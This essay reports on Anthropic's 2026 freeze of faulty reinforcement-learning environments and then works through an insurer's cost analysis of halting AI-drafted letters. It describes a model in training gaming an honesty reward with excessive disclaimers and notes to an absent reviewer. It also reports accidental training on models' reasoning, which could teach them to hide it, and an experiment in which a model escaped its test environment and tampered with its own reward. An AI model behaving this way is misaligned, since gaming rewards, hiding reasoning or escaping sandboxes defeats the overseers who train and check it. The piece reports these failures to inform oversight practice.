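Anthropic had to stop part of its production line in spring 2026. It trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for good results. Each task, with its setting and scoring software, is called an *environment*. In a faulty environment, a model might learn *reward hacking*, which means cheating to earn the reward, for example by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem.

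Anthropic reported in its post of 31 August that in February it had noticed Mythos Preview, a model then in training, writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments responsible and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

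That dealt with one training run, but by spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Software reviewed every environment, but a person had to judge each one it flagged, and faults arrived faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained models on the reasoning they write out before answering. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of how current models behave.

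In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the training environments it was using in production for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software while the environments' owners tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to be certified again before it could be used in another training run.

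A freeze on changes makes sense when flags arrive faster than people can judge them. Suppose software flags 100 new environments a week and staff can judge 80. The backlog grows by 20 a week. During a freeze with no new flags, the same staff could clear a backlog of 320 in four weeks, but if the old rates resumed, it would return to 320 in another 16 weeks. A freeze therefore has to produce a lasting change, such as fewer faulty environments or faster review.

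Anthropic admits that its process still has faults. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The software missed other flawed environments entirely. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and wants to work with the environments' owners to make flags more accurate. More accurate flags would reduce the reviewers' work, but stricter criteria could add to it, and a shortage of people to judge flags was part of the original problem.

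An Anthropic experiment suggests how much a wrong dismissal can matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It did not misbehave to the same degree before this training. But training only on bad environments is an extreme case, so the result doesn't show how much harm a few of them do among thousands of good ones.

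All of this is Anthropic's own account, and it omits figures that an outsider would need to judge the review process: the number of environments, the rate of wrong dismissals and how long the flawed environments stayed in use. If 100 flags were correct, wrongly dismissing 1% of them would leave one flawed environment in training, and wrongly dismissing 30% would leave 30. Anthropic also doesn't say how large the backlog grew before the freeze, who ordered the freeze, or whether training continued on the existing environments in the meantime.

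The company suspects that its work on environments prevented worse incidents. That is plausible, but the freeze clearly wasn't enough. After the incidents it disclosed in July, it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some still needed human review at the end of August.

### When to stop, and who pays

If stopping is easy, people will sometimes stop a system that is working properly. Whether that matters depends mainly on how much the insurer halts and how quickly someone investigates.

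Suppose 100 letters about policies with add-ons are waiting to go out, and a reviewer suspects that the AI has stopped reading the add-ons. If the reviewer is right, 10 of the letters are bad and will cost $10,000. Holding all 100 costs $1 per letter per hour.

| What the insurer holds | Time to investigate | Cost of the halt | Worth it if the chance of a real fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 add-on letters | 3 hours | $300 | 3% |
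| 100 add-on letters | 24 hours | $2,400 | 24% |
| All 2,000 letters | 3 hours | $6,000 | 60% |
| All 2,000 letters | 24 hours | $48,000 | Never |

The insurer can tolerate many needless stops if it responds in three hours. If only one stop in 20 finds a real fault, the 20 stops cost $6,000 and save $10,000. If each investigation takes a day, the same 20 stops cost $48,000. The objection to easy stops is therefore sound when an organisation responds slowly. Liker and Meier partly accept it, advising against introducing the cord until a plant has a stable process and enough people to answer calls, because otherwise the calls overwhelm the helpers. Lean Blog mentions a hospital that routed its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

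Refusing to stop can lead to a longer stop later. In July 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts that too many of its American vehicles needed rework, and that a large enough backlog meant having to "stop the main plant". Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) contrasts this with Toyota's stops of a few seconds. This one case doesn't prove that a stop cord would have cost less, but it does show that keeping the line moving also costs money.

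False alarms and missed defects also affect different people. A worker who pulls the cord may have to explain a false alarm to a supervisor, but a defect that gets through has no consequences for the worker. Protection from reprisal, which the EDPS checklist recommends, doesn't make up for missing a daily target because of a halt. The insurer should therefore charge the lost time to the department that runs the AI, because that department can act on the fault.

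That department must not then eliminate the jobs of the people who answer the calls. Ford had created team leaders at Dearborn to respond when workers pulled the cord. Lean Blog relays Liker's account that Ford's finance staff then told the plant they would compare its costs with those of a sister plant without team leaders, and that the role might be eliminated. The leaders' wages were easy to count, unlike the defects they prevented.

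Halts make customers wait, and large ones also disrupt other departments, so a large halt needs someone senior enough to impose that disruption. In a separate security effort that also began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. No reviewer could have ordered that. A reviewer can reasonably have the authority to hold one kind of letter for three hours, with a manager deciding whether to extend or widen the halt.

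Restarting should take more evidence than stopping. Anthropic set exit criteria that each team had to meet before it returned to its earlier work. The insurer could have the corrected AI draft 100 letters on policies with add-ons and ask the specialist to read them all. If the AI were still getting 10% wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be about one in 38,000, so a clean batch would be convincing evidence that the AI had improved. But the error rate could still be as high as 3%, so the specialist should keep reading a sample after the insurer starts sending letters again.
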